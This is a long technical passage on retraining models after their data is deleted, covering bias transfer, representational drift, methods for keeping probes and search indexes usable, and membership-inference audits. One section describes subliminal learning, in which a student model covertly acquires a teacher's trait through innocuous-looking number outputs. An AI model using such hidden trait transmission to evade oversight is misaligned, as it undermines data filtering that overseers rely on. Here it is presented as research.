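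Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found much less transfer in language. They trained RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to identify occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before this training, they tried to debias the model, for example by subtracting a gender direction from its word vectors. The subtraction reduced gender bias in the model itself but barely affected the finished classifier. With or without it, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

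A version of RoBERTa that started from random weights, with no pre-training, ended up with nearly the same disparities across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce them. This helps to reconcile the two studies. Salman and colleagues' new images didn't contain the bias, so it must have come from the old model. Steed and colleagues retrained every layer on a great many biographies, which probably contained the same stereotypes as RoBERTa's original training text. The company's probe, with frozen layers and a few thousand labels, is closer to the image experiments.

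Steed and colleagues also balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, but the pre-trained model's disparities hardly changed. They note that equal counts don't alter the sentences in which those words appear.

Reducing bias in an upstream model can sometimes reduce it downstream. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports this result when researchers first trained the whole model to be less biased on one task and then adapted it to another. Changing the model's weights may have affected associations that subtracting one direction from its word vectors did not.

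### Which stage of training a bias comes from

Later studies compared stages of training directly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction dataset, using three random seeds for each combination. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate when the question mentions a high number. Models with the same pre-trained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

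This shows that the base model matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the original data, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. Itzhak and colleagues got the same result with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more alike but still differ in more than their data.

A test of the base model alone could have missed some of these biases. One score, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures whether the believability of a conclusion affects how a model judges valid arguments. It was close to zero for both base models, but after each model's usual instruction training it was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a latent tendency and that later training brings it out.

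Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed Olmo-3-7B through its published checkpoints. They asked it 4,442 questions such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and counted a bias when one answer made up more than 65% of the responses. They then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias "deep" if it persisted after the rewording and "shallow" if it did not.

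| Checkpoint | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep bias was present after pretraining, and later stages mainly added shallow bias. The company could make the same comparison without its deleted records, because the method needs only checkpoints.

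Having the training data doesn't guarantee an explanation for a fault. Vo and colleagues searched the public fine-tuning data for examples that could account for each of 1,590 biased answers, and found a clear source for only a small fraction. The company's deletion rule may therefore matter less than it seems for finding the single message that caused a fault.

Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones, because further training reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But shallow biases were more common to begin with. If the starting rates were those in the table's second row, both kinds fell by about two fifths of their starting rate.

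A repair to the base model can carry over to models built from it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that weight changes which reduced stereotyping in base versions of Llama and Mistral did the same in their instruction-tuned versions. The experiment shows that this particular fine-tuning had not removed the biases, but it does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify them. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases also carry over when users adapt a model only by prompting it.

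### Subliminal learning

Some tools, such as the smaller advertising models that Meta trains with help from GEM, learn from a model's outputs instead of its internal vectors. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described how such tools can inherit a trait through what they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student began to name cats as its favourite animal.

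The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. This may be because the same weights influence a model's choice of numbers and its preferences, in a way that varies between base models. When teacher and student share a base model, removing every mention of a trait from the student's training data may therefore not be enough to keep the student from acquiring it.

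Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a common origin is far from sufficient for subliminal learning. They used LoRA, the adapter method in Wu's drift experiment, and varied its rank, which limits how many independent directions an adapter can change. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. When the test used the same opening instructions as the training, one student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in 12.9%.

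The company changes all its model's weights each month, so on this evidence those updates carry little risk of subliminal learning. The risk would be higher for a small assistant trained with an adapter on the model's replies. However, Nief and colleagues tested only open models. The original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

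### Shared mistakes

Two tools built on the same model may fail on the same messages. If two filters each miss 10% of threats and their mistakes are independent, 1% of threats get past both. If they miss exactly the same threats, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models.

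A common origin is therefore only one possible reason for a shared mistake. Accurate models may also give the same wrong answer because it is more plausible than the other wrong answers, or because their developers trained them on much of the same web text. If the company bought a second filter from another supplier, it would need to measure how many threats both filters miss before relying on them together.

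### Finding the cause without the lost data

Suppose the company has just refitted its harmful-content probe to checkpoint 12, and staff notice that it misses fraud disguised as a routine invoice. The model may have learned from the web crawl or the May records to treat such messages as harmless, or staff may have mislabelled some politely worded fraud.

If the company still had the old data, it could repeat the May update without such messages and see whether the fault disappeared. That would be the most convincing test, and even full access to the finished model cannot replace it. Staff also cannot recheck old labels once the messages are gone.

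The company can still compare models. Staff would have 30 days to label a fresh set of current messages, fit the same kind of probe to every saved checkpoint and to an unrelated developer's model, and test all the probes on the same fraudulent messages.

| Which new probes miss the fraud | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| All of them, including the one on the unrelated model | The labels, or text that both models trained on |
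| Those on every company checkpoint, but not the one on the unrelated model | The first stage of training, or the model's design |
| Only those on checkpoint 4 and later | The May update |
| None of them | The previous labels |

Itzhak et al. and Vo et al. each ran part of this comparison, and their results show its limits. Even if the fault first appears at checkpoint 4, the May records may only have brought out a tendency the model acquired from the web crawl. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the May records from those of the update's other conditions, such as its learning rate or message order.

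The unrelated model differs in size, design and training data, so a better result doesn't show which difference mattered. A shared failure is also ambiguous, since even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. The company could rule out one explanation by having a second person label the messages independently. A small difference between two checkpoints may be chance, so the company should also refit each probe several times on different samples of the labels, as Carretero and colleagues did with their slides.

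### What good local labels can repair

The owner of a tool may be able to fix a fault without knowing where it came from. Carretero and colleagues' classifiers did best when the training slides had no association between hospital and diagnosis, although the foundation models were the same throughout. An owner who knows about a shortcut can therefore choose labelled examples in which it does not predict the label. The experiment with faces suggests that this may not be enough while the layers below stay frozen.

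In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) got good results with frozen layers by changing how they trained the tool. They scanned the same tissue on several scanners. With vectors from any of eight foundation models, a linear classifier identified which of five scanners had produced an image at least 98.6% of the time. The team then trained diagnostic tools with two extra penalties, one for representing the same spot differently on different scanners and one for scoring the same tissue differently.

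In a test of whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the average AUC of tools built on one model, Virchow2, rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Different slides from the same patient received the same classification 97% of the time, up from 83%. Very large penalties made the tools less accurate, and the best penalty size varied from model to model.

The improvement came from paired scans, with no change to the diagnostic labels. The company could write its own pairs, such as the same fraudulent request phrased once as a threat and once as an invoice, and penalise the probe for scoring them differently. This would work only if the representation still contained some trace of the fraud.

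If the trace is gone, someone has to retrain the layers that lost it. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) offers the most direct evidence that local labels can help. Fine-tuning pathology models on the task's own diagnostic labels improved results on slides unlike those in the training set. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained models to ignore differences in stain and scanner. This raised every model's score on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366. The 20 models that Kömen and colleagues originally scored ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

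If the company retrained its model's layers in this way, it would have to repeat the repair after each monthly update.

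## Experiments on keeping tools usable without the old data

An operator can avoid some of these monthly repairs by training the model so that its representations stay close to those the tools were built on. The operator can also let the representations change and adapt the tools afterwards. Researchers have developed versions of both strategies that don't need the old training data, though most need something else from the past, such as an earlier checkpoint.

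### Replay with text the model writes itself

Replay normally needs old data. The invented company has deleted its old messages but still has a model that learned to predict them and can generate similar text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated text can replace the real data.

Before training on new data, they freeze a copy of the model. The copy writes text one token at a time, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities. The new training then minimises

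L = L_new + λL_replay

Here L_new is the usual prediction error on the new data, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old behaviour. In ordinary replay, L_replay is the prediction error on the old text. Marek and colleagues got better results with a penalty on changed outputs. At each position in the text, it compares the probability p(v) that the frozen copy gives to each possible next token v with the probability q(v) from the model in training:

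KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the frozen copy gives "refund" a probability of 0.8 and the new model gives it 0.5. If we treat all other tokens as one, the penalty is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

In one experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary training improved the model's maths but made it worse at predicting the web text. The model forgot least when trained with the KL penalty, with λ set to 10, and the penalty worked as well with generated text as with the original web text. Training a LoRA adapter taught the model less maths than ordinary training did and caused more forgetting.

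They also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a published model whose training data are secret. The model produced text resembling pretraining data when given only the marker that opens a document, including the start of a medical trial report and Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they applied it to the generated text or to public text that another developer had used to train OLMo 3.

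Ordinary replay of the OLMo text, by contrast, caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model learns a new distribution when it is trained to predict unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to its existing predictions. The company could therefore use public text for replay, but it should penalise changes in the model's outputs on that text instead of training the model to predict it.

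No penalty helps much if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues trained two small models on English and then on Spanish. The model trained on 20 tokens of English per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. For the model trained on 17,000, every improvement in Spanish made it worse at English. Developers sometimes train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter so that they are cheap to run, and a company that keeps training the same small model could reach this limit.

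Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single round of new training. Only a toy model had more than one round, learning four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Self-generated replay eliminated its forgetting, but those tasks are much simpler than learning from a year of customer messages.

### Why generated text may miss rare material

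Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with broad averages, which could stay the same while the model forgot something rare. Their sampling method gives a reason to expect this, because the frozen copy generates each kind of text about as often as its own probabilities imply. If one in 100,000 of its documents concerns a certain type of fraud, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The penalty would then protect the model's predictions about that fraud only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as predictions about more common material.

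The company could prompt the frozen copy for fraudulent messages specifically, but someone would have to know which frauds to request. In most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues started every generated document with a label for the corpus to indicate what kind of text to generate. The company can't request messages like those from May unless it labelled the May records during training.

Errors could also build up over successive updates. If training in June weakens the model's predictions about a rare type of fraud, the copy frozen in July will contain the weakened predictions, and July's training will try to preserve them. Using checkpoint 0 as the reference every month would avoid this, but it would not protect anything the model learned after the first month.

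### Stable outputs with moving representations

Even perfect replay might not keep the company's tools working. The KL penalty applies to the model's outputs, and the internal vectors that the tools read can change while the outputs stay the same.

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) found that small networks' representations changed even when the networks had access to real old data and remained accurate on earlier tasks. They trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in turn, each with five kinds of object, and replayed 300 stored images of every earlier kind. The classifier stayed accurate on the first task, but its representations of that task's images moved further with each new task. They also trained a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, on 18 simple cognitive tasks. Its accuracy on earlier tasks was almost always at least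 95%, but the correlation between its internal activity on the same trials at the first and last checkpoints fell to 0.59.

Something similar happens in animals' brains. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews many experiments in which neurons' responses to the same place or smell changed over weeks while the animal's behaviour did not. Van der Veldt and colleagues propose that artificial networks can drift in this way only when trained with methods that don't explicitly prevent changes to the weights. They regard drift as a by-product of continual learning, not as something that helps a network learn.

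### Holding representations in place

A developer can protect the tools directly by penalising changes in the representations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAE-FD* with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they train once on the base model and then freeze. After each new task, they save 200 examples and the vectors the model computed for them. While training on the next task, they run saved examples through the changing model and encode both the old and the new vectors with the SAE. One penalty applies if the overall pattern of SAE activations changes direction, and another if previously active entries become stronger or weaker.

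Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on eight tasks, one after another, ranging from financial sentiment to simplifying German text. With their method, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 0.46 percentage points by the end. In published results, adapters trained without protection against forgetting lost 18.5 points, and the best competing method lost 0.70. These comparisons are rough because the competing methods used different training settings.

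The paper's comparison with a simpler penalty, which matches the raw vectors without an SAE, is more informative. Vicuna-7B lost 0.96 points with the simpler penalty and 0.69 with the SAE version. Mistral-7B lost 3.33 and 1.47 points, respectively. The SAE helped on both models, but the simpler penalty already prevented most of the forgetting on Vicuna.

The frozen SAE also stayed usable, although it became less accurate. It explained more than 99% of the variance in the vectors at the start and more than 90% throughout the eight tasks.

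The company couldn't use this method as designed, because it requires keeping examples from every old task. Using fewer examples would not solve the legal problem, and it raised the average loss from 0.22 points with 400 examples per task to 1.45 points with 50.

In *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, Kong, Oh and Shin (2026) train a model to recognise the same objects in a series of styles, such as photographs and then sketches. For each object in each style, they store two average vectors instead of examples. One mostly describes the parts of the image that matter for recognition, and the other mostly describes the background and style. A small network learns to predict the first vector from the second.

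While the model learns a new style, the method feeds the old background averages through the current network and measures how far each prediction is from a fixed reference for that object. It penalises this distance, giving the most weight to the objects that have drifted furthest. On DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, average forgetting was 4.1 percentage points with the penalty and 14.5 without it. The stored averages for all six styles took up less than 14 megabytes. The method's final accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 66.4% for the most accurate competitor.

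These averages remain valid because Kong and colleagues train only the small network on top and never change the large network that computes the averages. If the company updated every layer, its January averages would become as outdated as its search index. If it froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones, tools attached to the frozen layers would never become outdated, but those layers would never learn from the new messages.

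### The cost of preventing drift

Si and Qin tested whether preventing drift makes later learning harder. They trained a network with replay plus a penalty that kept its internal vectors for a fixed set of first-task images near their original values. As they strengthened the penalty, the vectors moved less and accuracy on the first task held up, but the network was less accurate on new tasks while learning them.

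Another method tested, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. At the strength used, it kept the representations almost unchanged, and the network learned later tasks poorly.

These were small image networks, and Si and Qin acknowledge that a different penalty might prevent drift with smaller drawbacks. Their penalty held whole vectors in place at two stages of the network. Penalising movement only along the direction that the company's probe uses might interfere less with new learning, but it would not protect the search index or the SAE.

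### Query Drift Compensation

The alternative is to let the model change, then correct for the drift. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for search indexes in *Query Drift Compensation*. They trained a 137-million-parameter embedding model on five collections of questions and documents in turn, without access to the earlier collections. After training on each collection, they indexed its documents and never recomputed the vectors.

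Their method has four steps:

1. After training stage t, run that stage's questions through both the previous model and the new one. Average the differences to get a drift vector, Δₜ = mean[fₜ(q) − fₜ₋₁(q)].
2. Store the drift vector. For an index built at stage s, add up all the later drift vectors to get the total drift, D = Δₛ₊₁ + … + Δₜ.
3. When someone searches that index, compute the query's vector with the current model and subtract D.
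4. Rank the stored document vectors by their cosine similarity to the corrected query.

The correction moves the query back into the old space, where the document vectors already are. It requires no old documents or questions. The operator needs the previous checkpoint only long enough to measure each drift vector.

Goswami and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 100 with a measure that gives more credit when relevant documents appear higher among the first ten. All the scores below are from after the fifth stage. "Distillation" means adding a training penalty for moving the vectors of the current questions and documents away from where the previous model put them.

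| Method | MS MARCO | NQ | HotpotQA | FEVER | FiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old index, no correction | 34.8 | 50.4 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Old index, corrected queries | 38.4 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 34.4 | 53.5 |
| Distillation, no correction | 37.6 | 52.6 | 65.8 | 63.7 | 34.3 | 50.8 |
| Distillation, corrected queries | 39.3 | 54.1 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 34.3 | 54.1 |
| All documents re-indexed | 33.8 | 45.7 | 62.9 | 73.5 | 34.4 | 50.1 |
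| One model trained on all five together | 39.2 | 50.7 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 33.8 | 54.1 |

The correction raised the score on all four earlier collections. FiQA was the last collection in the training sequence, so it had no drift to correct. When distillation was added, the average score matched that of a model trained on all five collections at once. Distillation suits the company because it uses only current messages and the previous checkpoint.

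The operator could also have kept all five checkpoints and used each one to search its own collection. Judging by the scores from immediately after each stage, without distillation, this would have averaged 54.7. Correcting the queries therefore recovered about three quarters of the loss from drift, with one model instead of five.

Surprisingly, re-indexing scored lower on MS MARCO and NQ than leaving the old index uncorrected. Goswami and colleagues give two reasons. Forgetting had made the latest model worse at encoding documents from the older collections. Document vectors had also drifted more than question vectors, which left the two poorly aligned even in the new space. The company may therefore have lost less than it seems by deleting the text of its support cases, since the old vectors can be better than new ones. This depends on the update making the model worse at encoding old material.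 If the company's updates improved the model in general, re-indexing would probably help, and research on image search has usually treated it as the best possible result.

The method has to identify which collection a query belongs to so that it can search the right index with the right correction. Goswami and colleagues suggest guessing the collection from the query's distance to each collection's average. The company doesn't have this problem because it built its whole index with checkpoint 0, so every query needs the same correction.

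### When one average shift is enough

Suppose the company's index holds a refund case at (3, 1) and a fraud case at (1, 3). Checkpoint 0 puts a new refund question at (3, 1), an exact match. An update then adds (−2, 1) to every vector the model produces from then on, which moves the question to (1, 2) but leaves the stored cases where they were. The question's cosine similarity is now 0.71 with the refund case and 0.99 with the fraud case, so the index wrongly ranks the fraud case first.

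To measure the drift, the company runs two current messages through both checkpoints. One moves from (2, 2) to (0, 3) and the other from (4, 0) to (2, 1). Both move by (−2, 1), so that is the average drift. Subtracting it from the question gives (1, 2) − (−2, 1) = (3, 1), and the refund case ranks first again. The current messages can be about anything because the update moved all messages the same way.

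An average shift can't undo a rotation. Suppose instead that refund cases are at (2, 0), fraud cases are at (−2, 0), and an update turns every vector by 90°. A refund question moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a change of (−2, 2). A fraud question moves from (−2, 0) to (0, −2), a change of (2, −2). These changes average to zero, so the correction does nothing. The refund question is now at a right angle to both kinds of case in the index, so it is equally close to each.

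Goswami and colleagues also tried dividing queries into 20 groups and using a separate drift vector for each. This raised the scores by at most 0.7 points, so most of the drift that such shifts could correct was common to all queries in their experiment. The company could check whether the same holds for its own updates by measuring how much the individual differences vary around their average.

### Training the new model to match the old one

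An earlier approach, backward-compatible training, avoids the need for correction. Shen and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for image search, where operators had to recompute the vectors of every stored image after an update. They trained the new model with an additional loss that penalizes errors the old model's classifier makes on the new model's vectors. This keeps the new vectors comparable with the old ones, so an operator can search the old index with the new model.

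The company could do something similar with its harmful-content probe. During each update, it could run the January probe on newly labelled messages and add the probe's errors to the training loss. This would protect the probe without requiring the original messages, but it might not protect the index.

Backward-compatible training has to be part of the update, so it can't make an index usable again after an incompatible model has replaced the old one. Customers who rent an embedding model and have no control over its training can't use this method either. Like other methods that keep representations stable, it may limit what the new model can learn.

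### Linear maps between models

A linear map with an offset can correct rotations and stretching as well as shifts. To fit one, the company would run the same messages through checkpoints 0 and 12, and choose a matrix M and an offset c that minimise

Σ‖Mh₁₂(x) + c − h₀(x)‖²

In the 90° example, the map that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) sends the refund question from (0, 2) back to (2, 0). Netflix uses a linear map for the same purpose.

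The map can also move a probe to a new checkpoint without labels. The old probe's score on a mapped vector is w·(Mh + c) + b, which equals (Mᵀw)·h + (w·c + b). This is a linear probe for checkpoint 12. If the old probe had w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the new one in this example has w = (0, 1) and b = −1. The old probe gave a threat at (2, 0) a score of 1, and the new probe gives it the same score at (0, 2).

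Fitting a general map takes far more data than measuring a shift. If every message's vector moves by the same amount, one message is enough. A general map for vectors of 768 numbers needs at least 769 messages whose vectors point in sufficiently different directions, and many more if the drift isn't exactly linear. The map may also fail on kinds of messages missing from the fitting data, such as a type of fraud that appeared only in the deleted records.

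In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used ordinary internet text to fit maps between smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained maps in both directions and penalised any change in a vector after a round trip. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped vectors from Pythia-160M was about as accurate on average as one trained on the larger model.

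Moving an SAE to a new model takes two maps. One sends the new model's vector into the old space, where the old SAE encodes and reconstructs it, and the other sends the reconstruction back. Because the maps are linear apart from their offsets, combining them with the old SAE's weights gives an SAE for the new model. Chen and colleagues found that such SAEs were clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, leaving as much as 42% of the variance unexplained for a pair of Gemma models. But for the Pythia pair, training that started from a moved SAE reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

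Features that respond to structure, such as the last comma in a list, moved fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to move either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues also moved directions that make a model reply in a particular language, and these worked better for more common languages. The company's named SAE entries, such as "mentions a refund", are mostly about meaning, so the company would need to check each one.

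Successive checkpoints of one model should be easier to map to each other than models of different sizes, because their vectors have the same length and the later checkpoint starts from the earlier one's weights. Chen and colleagues didn't test this case, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested it for probes, and the linear correction worked.

### What each method needs from the past

| Method | What the operator must have kept | Main limitation |
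|---|---|---|
| Re-indexing | The source documents in the index | The new model may encode old documents less well |
| Mapping by a shift or linear map | The old checkpoint, or both models' vectors for the same inputs | May fail on inputs unlike those used to fit the map |
| Refitting a probe | Labels together with the labelled messages, or the means to label new ones | Can inherit the new model's faults |
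| Refitting an SAE | Nothing old, only current messages | Entries may no longer match their names |
| Freezing the old checkpoint for the tools | The old checkpoint | The operator runs two models, and the old one learns nothing new |
| Holding representations still during training | The previous checkpoint, and for some methods old examples or averages | May impair new learning |

Only re-indexing needs the full text of the old documents, and those documents don't have to be the model's training data. For example, a law firm might use a rented embedding model to build a search index of court judgments without ever seeing the model's training data. If the model changes, the firm can re-index because it still has the judgments. The invented company can't re-index because its support cases were training data and are now gone.

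Saving the old checkpoint is the most flexible option, because the company can then run current messages through both models and fit a map at any time. If it can't keep the old checkpoint, it could save both models' vectors for each month's messages before deleting the older model, although those vectors may themselves count as personal data. Messages that staff write would avoid that problem, and the company could keep them indefinitely and run them through every new checkpoint.

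## What can be recovered about the lost training data

The company could keep its search index working for years without knowing what its model learned from the May records. Because the records are gone, it can't search them to trace the model's behaviour back to particular messages. It has to work from the model's weights and any notes staff made at the time.

### What an auditor can do with the full corpus

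The simplest check is a text search. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in those data.

Auditors also search for test contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data and inflate the model's score. Finding the questions doesn't show how much they inflated it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 210 billion tokens that included planted test questions with the correct answers. Planting questions four times raised the model's accuracy on them by about one percentage point, and planting them 144 times raised it by 19. An auditor who found four copies of each question would therefore have little reason to throw out the score.

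Word-for-word search misses training text that influenced an answer without resembling it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a Chinese translation of a passage about playing frisbee with a dog. One of the influential training texts was an English celebrity profile with a rough Chinese translation. The profile has nothing to do with dogs, but it could have helped the model learn to translate.

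Methods that find such texts are called data attribution. One of them, TracIn, uses the arithmetic of a training step. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in weight space that raises the loss on training example z fastest, so a step on z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on another input x by −η∇L(x)·∇L(z). If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1) and η is 0.1, training on z lowers the loss on x by 0.3. TracIn adds up these effects over saved checkpoints:

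influence of z on x = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(x, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t. Influence functions, an older method, estimate how the finished model would change if z had counted slightly more in training. They use the same two gradients and a large matrix that researchers compute from all the training data.

The company has the test input x, the checkpoints and the learning rates, but it no longer has any training example z. An auditor might estimate the matrix used in influence functions from similar text, but can't calculate a training example's influence without the example itself. Retraining methods also need the missing data, because they compare models trained on different subsets of the corpus. Even with the full corpus, attribution gives only estimates. Barez and colleagues note that its approximation errors build up over a training run and that its results vary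 with chance factors such as the order of the data.

### Testing a single message

A customer who kept a copy of her complaint can supply the missing z. The company can then run a membership inference test, which uses a model's behaviour on an item to estimate whether the item was in its training data and is therefore a "member".

The simplest way to test whether the model was trained on the complaint is to measure its loss on that text, because models usually predict text better after training on it. But a routine complaint is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. The company therefore has to measure the loss on similar messages that the model wasn't trained on, and set a threshold that only, for example, 1% of them fall below.

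Finding similar non-members is difficult. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, imagine an auditor who uses books from before 2020 as known members and books from after 2023 as known non-members. A classifier could tell the groups apart by their vocabulary and topics, so the audit would report a leak even in a model that had learned nothing. Messages that arrived after the last update are the company's most convenient non-members, but they could mislead the company in the same way.

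Cebere and colleagues correct for this by estimating how likely each item is to be a member from its content alone, then discounting the evidence from the model accordingly. The correction has little power when members and non-members hardly overlap. It also gives only a lower bound on how much the training process leaks, so it can't show whether the model trained on the customer's complaint.

Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, report some of the better recent results on language models. They have the model continue a text, repeatedly dropping the oldest tokens, until none of the original remains. The continuations tend to stay closer to the original if it was in the training data. Łapacz and Pawlak measure this closeness in 12 ways and combine the measurements with the score from an existing test.

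On Pythia-6.9B, whose training data are public, existing tests identified an average of 9% to 18% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adding the continuations raised the average to between 21% and 25%. The combined tests identified 73% to 76% of maths problems but only 5% to 7% of posts from the discussion site Hacker News.

Even these figures may be too high for the company. The benchmark version that Łapacz and Pawlak used includes a text among its non-members only if at most 20% of the text's seven-word sequences also occur in the training corpus. The two groups therefore differ in wording as well as membership, much like the books in the earlier example. Bordt and Pawelczyk found no signal when they ran an ordinary loss test on text that their model had seen only once. Their model was smaller than Pythia-6.9B, so the comparison isn't clean, but a complaint that appeared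 once in May is closer to their case.

The customer would also need the exact text. When Łapacz and Pawlak used the same amount of computation on slightly altered copies of each text, one of the best existing tests identified 10% of the training texts instead of 18%. They suggest that the evidence is concentrated at the exact text the model trained on. If so, testing a complaint retyped from memory might not reveal that the model trained on the original.

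She might instead give the model the opening of her complaint and see whether it writes the rest. Success would be persuasive but would not prove that the complaint was in the data. In another of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, though its training data contained none of them in that exact form.

Someone with access to the weights can examine gradients as well as outputs. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that process both images and text. The method compares an item's gradient with those of known members of the training data, ignoring the parts that don't help separate members from non-members. It had the highest AUC in all seven comparisons, between 0.64 and 0.93, while many tests based on outputs were close to 0.5.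 But the method needs known members, and after 30 days the company has none except those that customers can supply.

### How much a positive result is worth

If the company trained on every message it received in May, the customer doesn't need a test to know that her complaint was in the training data. If it instead trained on a random tenth of the messages and kept no list of which ones, the probability that her complaint was included is 10% before any test.

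Suppose the test catches 5% of members, meaning messages that were in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 customers each submit one message and about 100 of the messages are members, the test flags five of the members and nine of the 900 non-members. Five of the 14 flagged messages are members, so a positive result raises the probability that a message is a member from 10% to about 36%.

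A negative result changes the probability of membership even less. Of the 986 messages that test negative, 95 are members, so the probability falls only to 9.6%. The company couldn't honestly reassure a customer on that basis.

If a stronger test caught 25% of members at the same false-positive rate, a positive result would raise the probability of membership to 74%. If it caught 7%, as the best combined test did on Hacker News posts, the probability would be 44%.

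Evidence from several messages can also be combined. Suppose the company had selected by customer instead of by message, using either everything a customer wrote or nothing. If a customer submitted two messages and both tested positive on the weaker test, the probability that the company used them would be 74%, provided the errors were independent. Researchers call testing a whole collection this way dataset inference. Łapacz and Pawlak's method reduced the number of items needed for a statistically significant result in 61 of 86 settings, in several cases from 300–500 to under 150.

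However, adding more messages doesn't correct for badly chosen non-members. If this customer writes more predictably than the people in the comparison group, each extra message makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### When the auditor has no examples of the suspected material

An auditor may need to find out whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse material, which most people can't legally possess. Thaker, Kale and colleagues study this problem using harmless data in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2026). Their auditor can query the model about suspected items but has no examples from the same class as those items for building the test.

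Many of the strongest membership tests depend on shadow models. These are copies of the target model that the auditor trains on known data, to learn what score an item gets from a model that wasn't trained on it. A shadow model trained without any examples of a class gives that class almost no probability. The target model's ordinary confidence in the class then looks like evidence of membership, even for items that weren't in the target's training data.

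Thaker and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that they sorted into 20 broad classes. They left each class out of the auditor's data in turn and trained 16 shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test correctly identified an average of 1.4% of members from the missing class, compared with 1% for guessing.

Quantile regression worked better than shadow models. It trains a single model to predict, for each item, the score that only 1% of comparable non-members would exceed. The model partly generalized from the available classes to the missing one, and the test caught 3.8% of members. In a text experiment with a GPT-2 classifier, it caught six times as many members as shadow models did. But if an item has a 10% prior probability of being a member, a positive result from a test that catches 3.8% of members raises that probability to only 30%.

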